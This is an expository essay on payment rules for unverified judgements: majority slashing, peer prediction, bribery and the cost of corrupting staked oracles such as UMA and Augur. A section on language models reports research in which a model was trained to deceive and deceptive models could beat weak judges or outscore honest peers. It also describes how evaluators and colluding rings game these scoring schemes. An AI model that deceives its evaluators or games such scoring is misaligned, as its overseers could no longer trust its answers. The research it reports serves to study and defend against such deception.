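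Real checks seldom miss defects and raise false alarms at the same rate. Suppose the log file is hard to spot, so that only 40% of voters notice it, but false alarms occur on just 1% of sound patches. With one defect in ten, a voter who sees the problem is 82% sure that it is real. Yet the chance that a truthful peer reports it too is only 33%, and a large truthful majority would vote "sound". To get paid, she has to vote against her own belief. (If 80% of voters would notice the defect, the 33% becomes 72% and she can safely report it.)

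So this payment leads each voter to report the verdict they expect from the majority. That verdict is close to the one the evidence supports when faults are common and easy to see. It is furthest from the evidence when faults are rare or few people can recognise them, and those are the faults a company would most want to pay someone to find.

### Degrees of suspicion

Even the "yes" results in the table assume that a check returns a plain yes or no. Most readers of a patch instead form a degree of suspicion, which they then have to turn into a vote.

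*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) analyses this situation. In its running example, each person's reading is the sum of a shared component and private noise, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. People see only the sum. The organiser asks everyone to report "high" if their reading is above a threshold and "low" otherwise, and pays for agreement. If the threshold is exactly 0, the average reading, honest reporting is the best reply to honest reporting by others. Now suppose the threshold is 0.1 and somebody's reading is 0.11. She is supposed to report "high", but her best estimate of another person's reading is 0.055, halfway between her own and the average. The chance that the other reading exceeds 0.1 is only 48%, so she does better to report "low".

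Once people just above the line switch, the effective threshold rises, perhaps to 0.13. Then the people just above 0.13 have the same reason to switch. This continues until everybody reports "low" regardless of what they saw. This doesn't show up in an analysis with only two kinds of signal, because a person who knows only that she is above 0.1 would expect agreement 64% of the time. Voters would presumably call a defect "serious" only when they are much more suspicious than usual, so votes in the patch example would drift towards "sound".

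Changing the size of the reward can't solve the problem for everyone. *Peer Truth Serum (2017)* proves that no payment function makes truthful reporting a strict equilibrium for all prior beliefs. Suppose one voter thinks 10% of patches are defective and her check flags this one, while another thinks 64% are defective and his check finds nothing. Both now see a 31% chance that the patch is defective and a 38% chance that a truthful peer will report a defect. For any given vote, they therefore expect the same payment, so a payment that leads her to report a defect also leads him to report one, even though his check found none. The scoring rules that fix the rare-defect example, known as peer prediction, need more information, such as a known defect rate or votes on other patches.

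Beccuti and Schneider prove a related limit that bears on the one careful reader among careless ones. Suppose the others know so little that they would sincerely vote "sound" whatever their checks showed. Their votes then don't reflect whether the patch is defective, so her pay depends only on her own vote. The best a payment rule can do is make her indifferent between the two votes.

### Getting voters to expect the truth

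Now suppose three patches in ten are defective, so that truthful voting with 80% accuracy is an equilibrium. Everybody voting "sound" is also an equilibrium. Two truthful voters agree on 68% of patches, while two voters who always say "sound" agree on all of them. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity (2016)* describes this as a general weakness of peer-prediction payments, whose untruthful equilibria often pay more than truth-telling. If the majority only divides up what the minority loses, always voting "sound" pays no more on average than voting truthfully, but voters don't have to read the patch.

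Beccuti and Schneider give an example with three representatives who share a budget of 1.2 under a rule that pays only the winning side. In one equilibrium they work harder, reach the right decision 91% of the time and each keep about 0.08 after the cost of their effort. In another, which all three prefer, they are right 86% of the time and each keep 0.13. Adding representatives on the same budget leaves less to pay each one for reading. In large committees whose members all put in the same effort, the advantage over simply picking the more likely answer disappears.

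Voters can fail to settle on the truth even when they care about the outcome as well as the reward. In *Majority rule when voters like to win*, Callander (2008) analyses elections in which people want the better candidate to win and also want to have voted for the winner. The second wish creates many equilibria. Most of them use the voters' information poorly, and in some the electorate uses it to pick the worse candidate.

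Buterin's remedy involves people outside the vote. After a verdict, anyone can raise an alarm by depositing 50 times the normal reward. The system then splits into two copies, one for each answer, and users decide which copy to keep using. If they abandon the false one, a lone dissenter who was right gains 55 times the normal reward, and one who was wrong loses 60 times that reward. Voting against a majority known to be wrong is then always worthwhile, and truthful voting becomes the only equilibrium.

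That analysis assumes that the voter knows the truth. In the original example, with one defect in ten, a voter whose check flags the patch would lose about 25 rewards on average by raising the alarm alone. If she first finds a second voter whose check also flagged it, she can expect to gain about 14. So alarms could recover some of the lost evidence, as long as users can tell which copy is right. Anyone can reject the verdict in Buterin's example, that San Francisco is at four billion degrees. A disputed log file would be much harder to judge, and users may have no better evidence than the same 80% checks.

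### Early votes, discussion and unclear questions

Evidence is also lost when voters can see earlier votes. Suppose again that three patches in ten are defective, and that people vote publicly in turn, each for the answer they think likelier. The first votes "sound". If the second voter's check flags a defect, the two checks cancel out and the chance of a defect is back to 30%, so she votes "sound" too. She would have voted that way whatever her check showed, so the third voter learns nothing from her vote. He is therefore in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. However many people vote, they miss about 24% of real defects. Thirty-one truthful voters who could not see one another's votes would miss about one in 11,000. Beccuti and Schneider add that when votes are visible, representatives may wait and imitate others instead of informing themselves.

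A large holder can have the same effect without knowing anything. Suppose someone with 40% of the stake publicly commits to "sound". If the defect is real and everyone else votes truthfully, 80% of the remaining stake goes to "serious defect", which is only 48% of the total. "Sound" wins, so the others do best to vote "sound" too. When the other voters are right 80% of the time, as here, any holder with more than 37.5% of the stake can do this. If they are right only 60% of the time, a holder needs just under 17%.

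Commit-reveal stops voters from copying each other's votes or seeing the count before they commit. In Schuh's system, each voter publishes a single hash made from her vote, a random number and her own key. She reveals the vote and the random number only after the others have committed or the deadline has passed. Without the random number, anyone could hash the few possible votes and see which one matched. Including the key stops another voter from submitting the same hash as his own. A voter who never reveals her vote loses as much as one who votes with the minority, so she can't escape the penalty by staying silent when the count is going against her.

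But sealing a vote doesn't stop its owner from talking about it. Schuh notes that a voter can prove how she voted by disclosing her vote and random number, which anyone can check against the published hash. The holder with 40% can therefore still make a credible announcement. Kleros has studied a rule that lets anyone who obtains such proof take the voter's stake, but a large holder with a reputation might be believed without proof. Sealed votes also don't help in the rare-defect example, where everyone voted "sound" without seeing anyone else's vote.

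Discussion before the vote can help a great deal if people share evidence. A voter who posts the line of code that writes to the open log file lets the others check her finding in a minute, and "serious defect" may then become the answer everyone expects. A challenger has good reason to post such evidence, since she gets paid only if the vote goes her way. Sharing only conclusions can mislead. If one output in ten is defective, even voters who saw the problem could all honestly post "probably sound", and the thread would look like a consensus. *The dark side of the vote* (Morton, Piovesan and Tyran, 2019), which reports an experiment on majority voting with biased voters, found that information about which choices were popular helped when a minority was biased and did harm when a majority was.

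Interested parties can also plant evidence. Rahman and colleagues describe a 2024 betting market on whom an HBO documentary would name as the inventor of bitcoin. Somebody circulated fake end credits and a fake leaked email, but neither moved prices much. The traders knew the broadcast would soon settle the bet. When voters' pay depends on the vote itself, however, a voter who recognises a forgery still has to consider whether the others will believe it.

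When a question is unclear, voters also have to guess how others will read it. The answer to the company's question depends partly on who counts as an outsider, and a voter may think that a contractor with access to the internal server clearly does. But if earlier votes counted only people without a company account, she will expect that reading to win again and vote accordingly. A customary reading has some value because it makes verdicts predictable, but the company may be getting the answer to a question it didn't ask. The Polymarket dispute over whether a politician had worn a suit arose from a similar problem. A milder version can affect scores. Buterin describes how voters who expect others to shift a number slightly in one direction will shift their own to stay close to the median.

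### Facts that everyone can see

Defenders of majority slashing can accept most of this and reply that it concerns the wrong questions. Schuh argues that for objective questions, reasoning about what others expect others to say ends at the true answer. The arithmetic supports this for obvious public facts. Almost nobody gets the winner of a national election wrong once the result is official. Even a rare event is safe to report if it is obvious enough. Suppose a stock exchange closes unexpectedly on one day in a thousand, and voters are wrong about whether it was open once in ten thousand times. A voter who sees that it closed can be 91% sure that a truthful peer will say the same.

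Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, explain how these questions differ from the log file. They analyse games that pay two players for giving matching answers, such as labels for the same picture. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the other may not know the species. Waggoner and Chen prove that these games always have an equilibrium in which players report their common knowledge, meaning what both know, know that the other knows, and so on without end. An election result is common knowledge, or very nearly, but a leak that one careful reader has found is not, at least until she shows it to the others.

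They also prove that no method can reliably elicit anything more precise without either checking the answers or making assumptions about how information is spread among the players. This is a good argument for the simple rule. It needs one vote per person on one question, without estimating how common defects are or waiting for the truth to come out, and for public facts it collects about as much information as any method could. But the result does not guarantee that players will reach that equilibrium by reasoning. On a yes-or-no question, two players who are both almost certain of the answer can work through each other's best replies, step by step, and end up always reporting the opposite answer.

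In *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, Caragiannis and Schwartzbach (2022) study jurors who do not care which verdict is reached and would rather avoid effort. Jurors earn a reward for voting with the majority and may also face a penalty for voting against it. Using theory and simulations, the paper shows that suitable payments can produce the correct verdict with high probability. This result depends on assumptions about how effort improves a juror's understanding of the dispute, so it is least reassuring for disputes in which most jurors would miss the correct answer however hard they looked.

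How often real jurors settle on the truth has to be measured. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce (2020)* noted that nobody had studied the error rate of Kleros, so the idea that its jurors' focal point is the truth "remains conjecture". For software patches, a company could measure this by planting known leaks in some of them, putting all of them to a vote, and counting how many of the leaks voters report.

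## Paying for informative agreement: peer prediction

The evaluator who found a rare defect stood to lose money because the system paid her for agreeing with people who call most patches "sound". Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that also score a report only against other people's reports, but are designed to pay for how informative the report is rather than how many people agree with it.

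In the rare-defect example, one patch in ten is defective and checks are right 80% of the time, so truthful evaluators report a defect on 26% of patches.

### Scoring the prediction behind a report

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed a rule in which the system converts each report into a forecast. From the report "serious defect" it infers that a peer will report a defect with probability 0.385, and from "sound" that he will do so with probability 0.216. It then pays for the accuracy of the forecast, using a proper scoring rule, which is a payment that is highest on average when the forecast matches what the forecaster believes. A simple one pays

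1 − (x − q)²,

where q is the inferred probability and x is 1 if the peer reports a defect and 0 if he does not.

| Her report | Peer reports a defect | Peer reports "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| "Serious defect" | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| "Sound" | 0.39 | 0.95 |

After finding a defect, she can expect 0.763 from reporting it and 0.735 from hiding it. She still thinks her peer will probably say "sound", but that is no longer a reason for her to say it too. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) credits Miller and colleagues with the first rule that makes truth-telling a strict equilibrium without verification. "Strict" means that anyone who lies while everyone else tells the truth can expect to earn less.

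The system must know the defect rate and the accuracy of the checks to calculate these payments. If everybody says "sound" without reading, everybody gets 0.95, while truthful evaluators average 0.81. When everyone else says "sound", no evaluator can earn more by answering differently.

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) gets the missing statistics from the evaluators. Each gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Someone who answers k earns

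log(x_k / y_k) + α Σ_j x_j log(p_j / x_j),

where x_k is the share of evaluators who answered k, y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, p_j is her own prediction for answer j, and α is a positive weight. The second term pays for accurate predictions. The first pays for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

On a defective patch, 80% of a large truthful crowd report a defect, but the crowd's average prediction of that share is only 34%, so each person who reports one earns log(0.80/0.34), or about 0.85. On a sound patch, 20% report a defect against an average prediction of 24%, and each of them loses about 0.19. An evaluator who has found a defect therefore expects to gain 0.13 from the first term by reporting it and to lose 0.31 by hiding it.

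Truthful answers and predictions form an equilibrium here even though the designer knows nothing about defects. But the evaluators must hold the same beliefs about how common defects are and how reliable the checks are. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, also point out that guaranteeing this equilibrium requires infinitely many evaluators. Later variants work with small groups but still ask people for probabilities. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, consider this a poor basis for a practical system because people handle probabilities badly.

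### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

If evaluators judge several patches each, the system can measure how often two of them agree out of habit. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, pay an evaluator for each patch she shares with a peer according to

R = A − B.

A is 1 if the two give the same answer on the shared patch and 0 otherwise. B is an estimate of how often they would agree if each answered at random with their usual frequencies. In the simplest version, B is 1 if her answer on a second patch matches his answer on a third, and 0 otherwise. Those two patches are unrelated, so a match reflects only how often each person gives that answer.

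Each of her reports counts once in A and once in the B for some other patch. Suppose her check finds a defect and her peer is truthful:

- If she reports it, she matches him with probability 0.385 on the same patch and 0.26 on a different one, for a net +0.125.
- If she says "sound", the probabilities are 0.615 and 0.74, for a net −0.125.

When her check finds nothing, saying "sound" earns her 0.044, so honest work averages 0.065 a patch. Always saying "sound" earns 0.74 − 0.74 = 0 against a truthful peer, and 1 − 1 = 0 if everyone does it. The rule helps the careful reader of the log file that only 40% of evaluators would notice even more. A peer reports the defect 33% of the time on the same patch and 5% of the time on another, so reporting it earns her about 0.28.

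With two possible answers, the proof needs to check only four strategies: report what you saw, report the opposite, always say yes, and always say no. Every other reporting strategy is a mixture of these, and the payment is linear in the mixture. When peers are truthful, always giving the same answer earns nothing, and reporting the opposite loses money. Truthful reporting with full effort is therefore an equilibrium, provided the payments are scaled up enough to compensate for the effort. Dasgupta and Ghosh also show that no other equilibrium pays more, even if evaluators differ in skill. The designer need not know the defect rate, but the evaluators must be right more often than wrong, the patches must look alike before evaluation, and no evaluator may know which of her patches the system will compare.

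With more than two possible answers, paying only for exact matches can go wrong. Suppose evaluators grade defects as none, minor, moderate or serious. Someone who sees a moderate defect has reason to expect more "serious" reports than usual from her peers, so two evaluators can earn more by agreeing to call both grades "serious". Shnayder and colleagues fix this with correlated agreement. For each pair of answers i and j they define

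Δ_ij = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j),

the probability that two evaluators see i and j on the same patch, minus the probability that they see them on unrelated patches. A pair of reports scores 1 if its Δ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the system again subtracts the score for unrelated patches. "Moderate" and "serious" then count as a match, and nobody gains by merging them.

On average, truthful evaluators earn the sum of the positive entries of Δ. No other strategy can earn more, because each entry counts at most once. An evaluator who always gives the same answer earns nothing on average, because every row and column of Δ sums to zero. With only "defect" and "sound" as answers, the positive entries are 0.032 each and add up to 0.065, as before.

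The designer has to know only which pairs of answers are positively correlated, or estimate this from many reports. This extra generality matters in practice. Exact matching is safe when seeing one grade makes every other grade less likely. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave one another on 104 questions. About a third of the questions with three possible grades met this condition, and none of those with more than three did.

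The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. No strategy pays more than truthful reporting, and answering without looking pays less, but some careful misreporting may pay equally well. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the condition for strict truthfulness, which is that no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations. About half of the course questions met this condition.

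### What else evaluators can agree on

Any rule that compares reports only with one another has equilibria in which the reports contain no information. Subtracting B ensures that evaluators earn nothing from the simplest of these. But evaluators can also agree by reporting on something real other than what they were asked to judge.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown give the example of students who grade essays after a glance at their length or grammar. Suppose evaluators report a defect whenever a patch is longer than the median. Their reports always agree on the same patch and agree half the time on different patches, so each evaluator earns 0.5, nearly eight times what they would earn by reading honestly. Gao et al. prove that when signals like length exist, no payment rule based only on reports, without knowledge of how the evaluators' information is distributed, can guarantee that truth-telling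 is the best-paying equilibrium.

Shnayder and colleagues reply that evaluators have no reason to switch signals as long as the intended one yields a higher score than any alternative. It often can't when defects are rare, because even evaluators who never made a mistake would earn only 0.18 per patch when 10% of patches are defective, and 0.02 when 1% are.

Collusion works the same way. Suppose a ring of evaluators secretly agrees on a rule that uses a patch's file name to label half of all patches "defect". A member who follows the rule earns 0.5 when compared with another member and nothing when compared with an outsider. If she reported truthfully, she would earn 0.065 when compared with an outsider and nothing when compared with a member. Under random matching, following the rule therefore pays better than reporting truthfully once the ring contains about 11.5% of the evaluators, even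 before counting the effort saved. Dasgupta and Ghosh rule out collusion by assuming that evaluators don't know who their peers are, but the members of this ring don't need to know. A ring this small could not decide a vote, but its members would be paid for adding noise to the reports.

The proofs assume that evaluators have no interest in the reports beyond their pay. If reading a patch costs 5, the scores have to be multiplied by about 77 for honest work to pay for itself. An evaluator who hides a defect then earns about 19 less on average than one who reports it. The vendor with a contract worth 50,000 could easily offer an evaluator more than that to hide the defect.

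### Paid players and trusted graders

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) describe what they call the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction rule. They recruited over 3,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, for a Halloween game. In the game, children visit one of two types of house, which give out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. Each child secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was, truthfully or not. The clown compares the children's claims to decide what to pay them, using a rule that includes Miller and colleagues' rule as a special case.

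In four treatments, groups of three or four played games of 20 or 30 rounds, with just over 100 games per treatment. A fifth treatment had 411 single-player games. Players received $1.00 plus a bonus equal to their average reward, between $0.10 and $1.50, so they could not lose money.

One payment table paid $1.50 or $1.20 when everybody claimed the same sweet, while truthful players could expect $0.91. Most players settled on uniform claims when the payments favoured them. Other tables removed the equilibria in which everybody makes the same claim, or made them pay less than telling the truth, for instance $0.15 against $0.50. Players then avoided uniform claims but still were not truthful. Without peer prediction, most players consistently told the truth.

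This is a poor result for peer prediction, but the game differed from reading patches in several ways. Looking at a sweet takes no effort, so the experiment could not show whether such payments get people to work carefully. The same players also played together repeatedly and saw a summary of earlier claims, which made coordination easier. Voters in a staked system may have similar opportunities to coordinate, since votes become public once opened. The rule also scored one item at a time, without the subtraction that Dasgupta and Ghosh use. Shnayder and colleagues mention another study, with many possible answers, in which uninformative agreement did not seem to be a problem.

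Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that a buyer who can occasionally get a trusted evaluation should drop peer prediction altogether. They compare two schemes that each check a report against a trusted one with some probability t. When there is no check, the first scheme uses peer prediction and the second pays a fixed amount.

Suppose trusted evaluators are as accurate as the others, and checked reports are also scored by R. In the first scheme, truthful evaluators earn 0.065 a patch whether or not there is a check, while evaluators who go by length earn 0.5 without a check and nothing with one. Truthful evaluators earn more only if 0.065 > 0.5(1 − t), which means checking over 87% of reports. In the second scheme, going by length earns nothing extra at any t. If the reward for passing a check is large, checking a small share of reports is therefore enough to make honest work the best choice,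 whatever the other evaluators do. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that the second scheme needs fewer trusted reports under a condition that every applicable peer-prediction rule they knew of satisfies.

Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checking as very wasteful at the scale needed, though without giving the formal argument. The disagreement depends largely on whether evaluators have something easy to coordinate on. With software patches they plainly do, which favours spot checks. But the reward for a checked report must still account for rarity, since an evaluator paid simply for matching a trusted report would again hide a rare defect. Spot checks also need someone whose judgement the buyer already trusts, and there may be no such person for the summary of the tenants' dispute.

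### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to answers written by language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely model t's answer A_t is, first on its own and then with model s's answer A_s in view. Model s earns

log Pr(A_t | A_s) − log Pr(A_t),

added up over all pairs of models and all experts. An informative answer should help predict what others say, including their mistakes. The expert need not be able to solve the problem itself.

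If all the models and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays more. Qiu and colleagues' new theorem drops the assumption of shared beliefs. It assumes instead that everyone's beliefs are drawn from one population and differ by a bounded amount. With probability 1 − δ, no participant can then gain more than ε by lying alone, as long as the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

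(16(I + L)/ε) · log((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ),

where I bounds how strongly one answer can shift the odds of another, L bounds how far beliefs differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. With I + L = 5, ε = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, this requires about 720 of each. That is a sufficient number, and fewer may do. But the theorem no longer says that honesty is the best-paying equilibrium, and it does not cover collusion.

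The experiments used far fewer models. In one, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it on pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects, and the only expert was a model with 135 million parameters. This retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than retraining on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge model.

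The results varied more when Qiu and colleagues used the scores to evaluate answers. Judge models did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the expert was over 100 times smaller than the models it scored. But a larger expert could make the scores misleading. Across individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. A 7-billion-parameter judge that graded answers directly reached 0.24. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by testing candidates on a few questions with known answers, so the method still needs some ground truth.

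They also varied the number of deceptive models in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deception earned more than honesty once two of the four were deceptive, so something like an honest majority was again necessary. With a much smaller expert, honesty still earned more when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have several language models label another model's answers as correct or incorrect. They divide the questions into two sets. For each pair of labelling models, they count the four combinations of labels in a 2 × 2 table for each set. They then take each table's determinant, which is the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts. The reward is the product of the two determinants. A model that always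 gives the same label leaves a row of zeros in each table, which makes both determinants zero, so it earns nothing. Under mild assumptions and with at least four questions, truthful labelling gives a model the highest expected reward whatever the others do.

Chen and colleagues report that factual accuracy on standard tests was more than 10% higher than with existing methods, and that models with 7 billion parameters could match or beat models with 65 billion. Their updates keep each model close to a reference policy such as truthful labelling, so the results are weak evidence about models that start out colluding. They also describe the reward as never negative, which is true on average but not in every sample. For example, two models might agree on both questions in one set, once on each label, and disagree on both questions in the other set, once each way. The determinants are then 1 and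 −1, so the reward is −1.

Neither project put any money at stake. The scores served to rank models or adjust their behaviour, and a negative score cost nobody anything.

### When a low score costs money

Dasgupta and Ghosh intended their scores to set payments, and noted that adding 1 to each score would keep the payments from going negative. A staked system would instead deduct negative scores from the evaluator's bond, so an honest evaluator could lose money because of noise in the scores.

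In the simplest version of their rule, an evaluator scores −1 when she disagrees with her peer on the shared patch but matches him on the two unrelated ones. In the rare-defect example, an honest evaluator among honest peers scores −1 on 19.7% of patches. Someone who never reads the patches and always says "sound" scores −1 on 19.2% if her peers are honest, and never if they all do the same. So a system that slashed every −1 and ignored the positive scores would slash honest evaluators slightly more often than those who never read. Honest work pays only because it earns +1 more often, on 26% of patches compared with 19% for always saying "sound".

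A system that pays for positive scores and charges for negative ones can reward honesty on average, but individual payments vary widely. If the scores are multiplied by 77 to cover a reading cost of 5, an honest evaluator loses 77 on about one patch in five, and two such losses in a row would exhaust a bond of 100. Adding 1 to each score before multiplying removes the losses, but the company then pays about 82 per report for work that costs 5.

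Another option is to slash evaluators only after they have a long record. Suppose the system slashes anyone whose average score falls below half the honest average, and the scores are independent. After 100 scores, it would slash about a third of honest evaluators and miss nearly 30% of those who always say "sound". After 1,000, it would slash about 6% of the honest evaluators and miss about 5% of the others. Estimating B from many patches instead of one pair roughly halves the variance, so the system needs fewer scores.

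The original proofs show that truth-telling gives the highest expected score. That is enough when pay rises in proportion to the score, but not when an evaluator loses money only for scoring below a threshold. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) studies a stronger property: for every possible threshold, truth-telling gives at least as good a chance of clearing it as any other strategy. The single-patch scores above lack this property, because always saying "sound" gives a slightly better chance of avoiding a score of −1.

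## What it costs to buy a majority

The vendor of the billing patch could secure its contract worth 50,000 by buying voting tokens or by paying their holders to vote its way. Designers of staked oracles usually argue that either would cost more than a wrong verdict could bring in.

### The economic-security claim

The cost of corruption is what an attacker must spend to force a wrong verdict, and the profit from corruption is what she gains by it. In its older documentation, UMA accepted that anyone can corrupt a blockchain oracle for a price, and committed to keeping that price above the profit. It took the cost to be the price of 51% of the voting tokens. Each contract that relied on UMA's votes had to report the most an attacker could take from it, and the tokens that took part in votes had to be worth more than twice the sum of these amounts. If they were worth too little, UMA would raise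 its fees and use the money to buy and destroy tokens, which should raise the price of the rest.

Peterson and colleagues made much the same claim for Augur, where fees also depend on how the token's value compares with the money in its markets. UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025) repeats the claim and describes the price of truth as "exactly the cost of corruption".

The cost of a majority, on this view, is

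token price × number of tokens × share staked × turnout × share of votes needed.

UMA's price and stake change daily, so this example uses round numbers. If there are 100 million tokens at $1 each, holders have staked 20% of them, and 80% of the stake votes, a simple majority takes 8 million tokens. Those tokens cost $8 million, although all the tokens together are worth $100 million.

UMA's *DVM 2.0* describes the voting system UMA introduced in 2023, in which at least 65% of all staked tokens must agree, so low turnout doesn't reduce the number an attacker needs. In the example, a false verdict needs 13 million tokens, or $13 million, if the attacker acquires tokens that are already staked. If she buys unstaked tokens and stakes them, she needs about 37 million, because her stake also increases the total.

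But the high threshold makes it easier to block a verdict. If 20% of the stake doesn't vote, anyone with just over 15% can keep the others below the 65% threshold. The question then moves to the next round, and at launch voters could delete it after four such failures. A vendor that just wants to avoid a bad verdict might need only $3 million of tokens.

*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the open interest in 3,029 disputed Polymarket questions from before June 2026, meaning the money still bet on each answer, with the dollar value of UMA's voting stake at the time. The open interest exceeded 65% of the entire stake in 24 cases, or 0.8%. By this measure, UMA's stake was large enough for nearly every disputed question taken alone.

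The largest markets have far more money at stake. UMA says it settled $3.6 billion of open interest on the 2024 US presidential election without a dispute. Its old rule would have required participating tokens worth $7.2 billion, or $450 for each of the 16 million that vote in the example. The $3.6 billion looks more like total trading volume, which counts the same money many times. But even if an attacker could have captured only a twentieth of it, the rule would have required each token to be worth $22.50.

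### The winning side keeps its stake

These comparisons make the oracle look safer than it is, because an attacker who buys $13 million of tokens still owns them after the vote. The attack costs her only what she loses if the tokens are taken or fall in value. Majority slashing doesn't take her tokens, because she controls the majority and the program treats the majority's answer as correct.

Slashing even pays an attacker who wins the vote. UMA's penalty, which at launch was 0.1% of stake for each wrong or missed vote, goes to the voters on the winning side. If the attacker's 13 million tokens carry the vote, the holders of the other 7 million lose 7,000 tokens to her. Buterin noticed the same thing about blockchain mining, where an attack large enough to succeed costs the attacker nothing and gives other miners a reason to join.

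Liu and colleagues call systems such as UMA and Augur "voting-final". They open with the example of a Polymarket question about a minerals deal with Ukraine, which settled as "Yes" although there had been no deal. Traders who think a vote was corrupt cannot use the vote itself to prove it, so any loss to the winners has to come from the market for the token, from users who abandon the winners' version of the system, or from a court.

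### A fall in the token's price

If people stop trusting the oracle, its token should lose value, and whoever holds the most tokens loses the most. UMA's *Known Issues* assumes in its analysis of bribery that the token becomes worthless after a successful attack. In that case, an attacker with 13 million tokens loses $13 million. If the price falls by only 30%, she loses $3.9 million, and an attack that brings in $5 million is worthwhile. She may also have borrowed the tokens or bet on their price falling, in which case she loses less or even makes money from the fall.

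The bigger weakness is that a fall in price hurts honest holders as much as corrupt ones. a16z crypto's *The cryptoeconomics of slashing* explains why this gives a holder reason to accept a bribe. If the attack is going to succeed anyway, her tokens lose their value whether or not she takes the bribe, so she is better off taking it, however small it is. If the attack is going to fail, her tokens are safe either way, and she is better off as long as the bribe is larger than the reward she gives up.

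That reasoning leaves out the chance that her own vote decides the outcome. Suppose 2,000 people hold 10,000 of the staked tokens each, and the price would halve after a successful attack. Each would lose $5,000. If taking the bribe raises the attack's chance of success by one percentage point, it costs her $50 on average. An attacker who needs 1,300 of these holders could therefore bribe them for about $65,000, plus any voting rewards they give up, while their tokens lose $6.5 million in value. A single holder with 13 million tokens would want at least $6.5 million, because her vote alone would decide whether the attack succeeds.

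An earlier bound by Budish put the cost of bribing miners to join a majority attack at the losses they would suffer if it succeeded. Newman (2023) shows in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* that the true cost can be much lower, because each small miner barely affects the result and most of the damage falls on others. The argument doesn't depend on what people vote about, so it applies equally to judgements. Spreading tokens widely protects against a few holders colluding, but it makes the holders cheaper to bribe.

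A fall in price deters no one if the stake is in a currency whose value doesn't depend on the oracle. Eigen Labs' EigenLayer lets people who have staked ether, Ethereum's currency, pledge the same stake to other services. As a16z crypto points out, the price of ether would hardly move if one of those services failed. Bonds that evaluators of AI outputs posted in ether or dollars would likewise hardly lose value if the evaluation system failed.

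### Forks and courts

A fork is meant to confine the loss to the attackers. When a dispute in Augur grows large enough, the system splits into one copy for each answer. Holders must move their tokens into one copy and can't move them back. If traders then use only the truthful copy, tokens in the false one lose their value, while those of honest holders keep theirs. Eigen Labs designed its EIGEN token on a similar principle. Someone who believes a majority lied can put up a bond and propose a new version of the token in which the accused lose their holdings. Everyone else then decides which version to accept.

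This is a stronger deterrent than a general fall in price, because an attacker who holds most of the tokens still can't force anyone to buy them. But like the alarm described earlier, it works only if outsiders can tell which answer is right, so Eigen Labs limits its proposal to clear-cut faults. A fork is also too disruptive to use for a contract worth 50,000, and attackers who know this can keep their frauds small. Forking a token doesn't recover dollars the program has already paid to the wrong traders.

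Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, ask when a blockchain can make attackers pay without harming everyone else. They call a system with this property "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse". The attacks in question make honest users accept two conflicting histories. The results depend on how the network behaves:

- If messages always arrive within a known time and honest stakeholders stay online, a system with slashing can have the property as long as the attacker holds less than two thirds of the stake.
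- If messages may be delayed for an unknown period, no system can have it once the attacker holds a third. As Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, summarise the problem, the attacker can use the delay to withdraw her stake before anyone punishes her.

The positive result depends on proof of cheating. Someone who helps create two conflicting histories has to sign both, and any computer can check the two signatures. A voter who calls a patch sound signs only one message, which looks the same whether she was bribed, mistaken or right. So the result does not apply to judgements, even on a perfect network.

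A court could examine bank records and emails, and might award damages beyond the stake. Chung and Liu-Zhang observe that ordinary collateral works because the bank, rather than the borrower, seizes it. However, a trader would first have to find out who controls the accounts that voted, and they may belong to people in several countries. The trader would then have to show that these people did something unlawful, and giving a wrong opinion usually isn't. Courts may deter a large, identifiable holder who takes a bribe in writing, but they are unlikely to deter hundreds of anonymous holders who each earn $50.

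### Profits outside the system

To keep the cost of buying a majority above the profit, someone has to know the profit. UMA asked contracts to register and report it, but a contract can read a public verdict without registering. UMA calls this "parasitic usage" and admits it can invalidate the economic guarantee.

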